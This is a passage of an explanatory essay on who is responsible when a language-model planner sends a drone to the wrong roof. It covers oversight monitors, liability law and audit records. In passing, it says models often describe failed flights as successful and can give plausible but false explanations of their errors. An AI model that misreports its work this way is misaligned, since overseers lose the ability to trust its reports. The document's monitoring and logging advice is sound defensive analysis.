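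For its highest level of automation, EASA proposes an oversight system, independent of the AI, that monitors the AI, limits or overrides it, and alerts a person. One of EASA's examples at this level is a person supervising a fleet of drones. Ramos Silva and Burke say that DroneServer limits the model but doesn't alert anyone. The plan check in the caretaker's system would likewise need an alarm that tells the supervisor when the check starts refusing commands.

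No published aviation standard yet explains how to assure AI. The first, ED-324/ARP6983, was still a draft in November 2026. Its initial issue covers only supervised machine learning (training on examples with known answers) in systems that don't change in service. Developers also train language models in other ways, so even the finished standard won't give the caretaker's company a procedure for approving its planner.

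### A wrong roof and an injured visitor

Suppose a company has permission to fly and follows its conditions. The caretaker asks for a photograph of the north roof. The planner gives the job to drone B but writes "south_roof" as the destination. The plan passes every check, as plans with this kind of mistake can. The supervisor looks at the map for four seconds and approves it.

Staff have closed the yard below the north roof, but people are still using the entrance below the south roof. Drone B hits a new cable that isn't on the map, falls and injures a visitor.

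The injury needed a wrong destination, an approval, an open entrance and an unmapped cable. Different people could have prevented each of them.

**The supervisor** had the request and the plan, and could have compared them. Four seconds should have been enough to spot the error if the display showed "north roof" next to "south roof", but many careful people would have missed it if the display showed only a line on a map among several others. The supervisor could not have known about the cable.

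**The operating company** decided how many plans the supervisor had to approve, which areas to close and how often to update the map. If 1% of plans contain serious mistakes and the supervisor catches 80% of those, as assumed earlier, about 6 of 3,000 plans a year would be approved despite a serious mistake. The company couldn't have predicted this particular flight, but it could have expected a seriously flawed plan to get through about every two months. The simplest precaution was to have the plan check accept a roof only if staff had closed the ground below it that day.

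**The integrator**, the firm that connected the model to the drones and built the display, knew that the plan check doesn't compare a plan with the request. It could have added a small program that warns when a request contains "north" and the plan contains "south". This would catch this error, but not a mistake about "the roof over the canteen".

**The model's developer** knew that its model sometimes confuses instructions, but had no information about the site. It could have documented the model's weaknesses and given notice of new versions, but it could do little to stop this particular error.

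**The drone maker** supplied an aircraft that flew where it was directed. The maker would be more likely to be held responsible if it had advertised obstacle sensors that could detect cables, or if a parachute had failed to open.

On these facts, the operating company had the most knowledge and the cheapest remedy, so most of the responsibility belongs there. The integrator comes next. A few additional facts could change that:

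| If an investigation finds that | More responsibility falls on |
|---|---|
| The display clearly showed both roof names and the supervisor had time to read them | The supervisor |
| The company had seen two earlier flights to wrong roofs and changed nothing | The operating company |
| The integrator's own tests had shown the error | The integrator |
| The developer had changed the model without changing its version name | The model's developer |
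| The drone's sensor had detected the cable and the drone flew on | The drone maker |

### Whether machine decisions leave a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that perhaps nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the things that learning machines do. He starts from the common view that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. A machine that learns from experience changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory. Neither the manufacturer nor the user can then fully predict or control it, so it would be unfair to blame either.

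The caretaker's planner fits this description only in part, because its model doesn't learn between updates. But the same request can still produce different plans, and nobody can predict which one will be wrong. Matthias's argument therefore applies to individual mistakes.

It is much weaker against the operating company as a whole. A company that can expect six wrong flights a year can foresee the kind of accident that will happen and take precautions against it. Similarly, an employer can't predict which worker will misread a label but still has to store dangerous chemicals safely.

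Even so, part of the gap remains. If the company had closed the ground below both roofs, tested the planner on thousands of requests and scanned for cables that morning, and a visitor had climbed a fence and been hurt anyway, nobody might deserve blame. The visitor can still receive compensation, because the law can make someone pay without finding fault. German law, for example, makes the keeper of an aircraft liable for injuries the aircraft causes to people on the ground, even if the keeper was not careless.

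An investigator can show that the model wrote "south_roof" but may never find out why. Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much, since it can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the error.

### Whether the nearest person gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system may absorb the blame in the same way and protect the technology and its makers, even though that person had little control over what happened.

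One case partly supports this. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Accident investigators at the NTSB criticised the company's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers, but also found that the driver had been looking at a phone. The driver had some control and failed to use it, so was partly to blame. Even so, the case shows how unevenly the consequences can fall when several parties contribute to an accident.

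The approval step in the caretaker's system creates the same risk. It puts the supervisor's name and the time of approval on every plan, but the flight's records may not show the decisions that made the error hard to see, such as the layout of the display or the number of approvals per hour. An investigator who reads only those records will identify the supervisor first.

A company can test for this before an accident. Even if supervisors find 80% of planted mistakes, as in the practice test described earlier, the company shouldn't treat an approval as proof that the plan was right. If they find only 30%, the approval step mainly gives the company someone to blame, and it should change the display or the workload.

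### Assigning duties in advance

Regulators mostly take a third approach and assign duties before any flight. The FAA's waivers name a responsible person, and the Part 108 proposal gives duties to the company, the operations supervisor and the flight coordinator. This avoids much of the argument about who could have foreseen a mistake, because each party answers for its own duties.

Clear responsibilities matter more as a fleet grows. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* lists confusion over "who approved what" among the problems of controlling several drones as one system. An emergency team needs a clear way to refer a decision to someone more senior. Where drones monitor a site all year, its operators need a way to review decisions later.

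A duty is only fair if the person who holds it has the information, time and authority to carry it out. If the responsible person on a waiver can't ground the fleet without asking the sales department, the company has created another crumple zone. For the caretaker's fleet, a workable division would be:

| Duty | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Keep people away from every permitted destination | Operating company |
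| Set the number of drones and approvals per supervisor | Operating company |
| Compare the destination with the request before take-off | Supervisor |
| Test the planner, plan check and display together after each change | Integrator |
| Announce model changes and keep old versions available for a stated time | Model's developer, under contract |
| State what the drone's sensors can't detect | Drone maker |

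The contract with the model's developer may be the hardest part to get, because a small company has little power to change a large developer's standard terms. If the developer won't promise notice of changes, the integrator has to test the model more often or choose one it can run itself.

Armed forces also depend on assigned authority, and their decisions are graver. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate these weapons must also follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive doesn't say that a person must approve every action, so one operator with many vehicles might approve a plan for the whole group. Permission to move should therefore be separate from permission to attack.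 An order to search a valley shouldn't also authorise a strike on whatever the drones find there, and the record should name the person who authorised each use of force.

### Who pays under EU law

The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, so it covers both the planner and the model behind it.

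In the worked incident, the visitor could claim against the integrator as the manufacturer of the planning system. If the model itself was defective, its developer could also be liable as the maker of a component. Each liable party owes the visitor the full amount, and they can then divide the cost among themselves. If the drone worked properly, its maker owes nothing under these rules.

The supervisor's approval doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the visitor, because under the directive a manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and another person's mistake together cause the harm. This gives integrators a reason to build a better display instead of relying on a confirmation button for legal protection.

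The hard question is whether the planner was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The integrator could argue that everyone knows language models make mistakes and that the manual required a human check. The visitor could reply that a system for flying drones near people should be able to distinguish "north" from "south". The visitor's argument looks stronger, because a simple program would have caught the error, but a court would have to decide.

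Someone who builds a planner for their own use can also count as its manufacturer, as can a company that substantially changes a product after buying it. Replacing the language model might count as a substantial change. Free open-source software is exempt when nobody supplies it commercially, but a firm that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects the software causes.

The directive also helps people who can't inspect the software. If the visitor presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective. A company that keeps poor records can therefore lose a case it might otherwise have won.

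The operating company's liability comes mainly from national law, such as the German rule on aircraft. Claims against the company and the manufacturer can proceed at the same time.

The EU's AI Act leaves detailed requirements for drones and the equipment that controls them remotely to aviation law, which has to take account of the Act's rules on matters such as logging and human oversight. A planner on a ground computer probably counts as such equipment, though the Act doesn't mention planning software. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving technical information to companies that build the models into their own products. An integrator should ask for this information.

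### The records that make an answer possible

Regulators already require some records. Under the Part 108 proposal, a company would have to keep the date, time, route, purpose and staff of every flight. It would also have to report any loss of control and any damage above $500. Those records would show that drone B flew to the south roof, but not whether the mistake came from the caretaker, the model, the integrator's software or the supervisor. That takes a fuller set:

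| Record | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| The request in its original words, with the sender and time | Did the caretaker ask for the north roof? |
| The state snapshot, fleet register and map version | What information did the planner have? |
| The model version, its settings and its fixed instructions | Had anything changed since the last test? |
| The plan exactly as the model wrote it | Did the model make the error, or did a later program? |
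| Every refusal by the plan check, with the rule that caused it | Had the check rejected earlier plans for this request? |
| The approval, with the name, the time and a picture of the display | What could the supervisor see, and for how long? |
| The commands sent, and flight data from a source the model can't alter | Where did the drone go? |

DroneServer covers part of this list. It logs every call without storing passwords, and it labels each refusal with an identifier for the rule that caused it. The file should also include the model's account of the flight, but only as a record of what it reported to people, because models often describe failed flights as successful.

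The best flight data come from a source outside the planning system, such as the log in the drone's autopilot. Ryent's waiver also requires the drones to broadcast their identity and position, so someone else's receiver could supply a second record. The planner and the flight team should be able to add to the records but not change them.

The clocks on all the computers need to agree. If the supervisor's clock is three seconds slow, an approval stamped 10:04:05 may have come after a command stamped 10:04:07, and nobody could tell from the timestamps whether the drone left before or after the approval.

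Storing these records costs little. If each reading of a drone's position and battery level takes 100 bytes, recording three drones once a second for ten minutes takes 180 kilobytes. With another 20 kilobytes of text per mission, 3,000 missions a year would need about 600 megabytes, not counting pictures. Requests and pictures can contain personal information, so the company should limit who can read them and delete routine records after a fixed period. It should keep records of accidents and near misses for longer, because under the directive an injured person has three years to claim after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable.

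A complete record also lets an investigator repeat the planning call. The model may answer differently each time, so a hundred repeats with the same input are more useful than one. If the model chooses the south roof in 30 of them, ordinary testing should have revealed the problem, which counts against the integrator and the operating company. If it never chooses that roof, the error's true rate is probably below 3%, which made it much harder to find in advance. The test needs the same model version, so the company should run it soon after an accident, before the developer withdraws that version.
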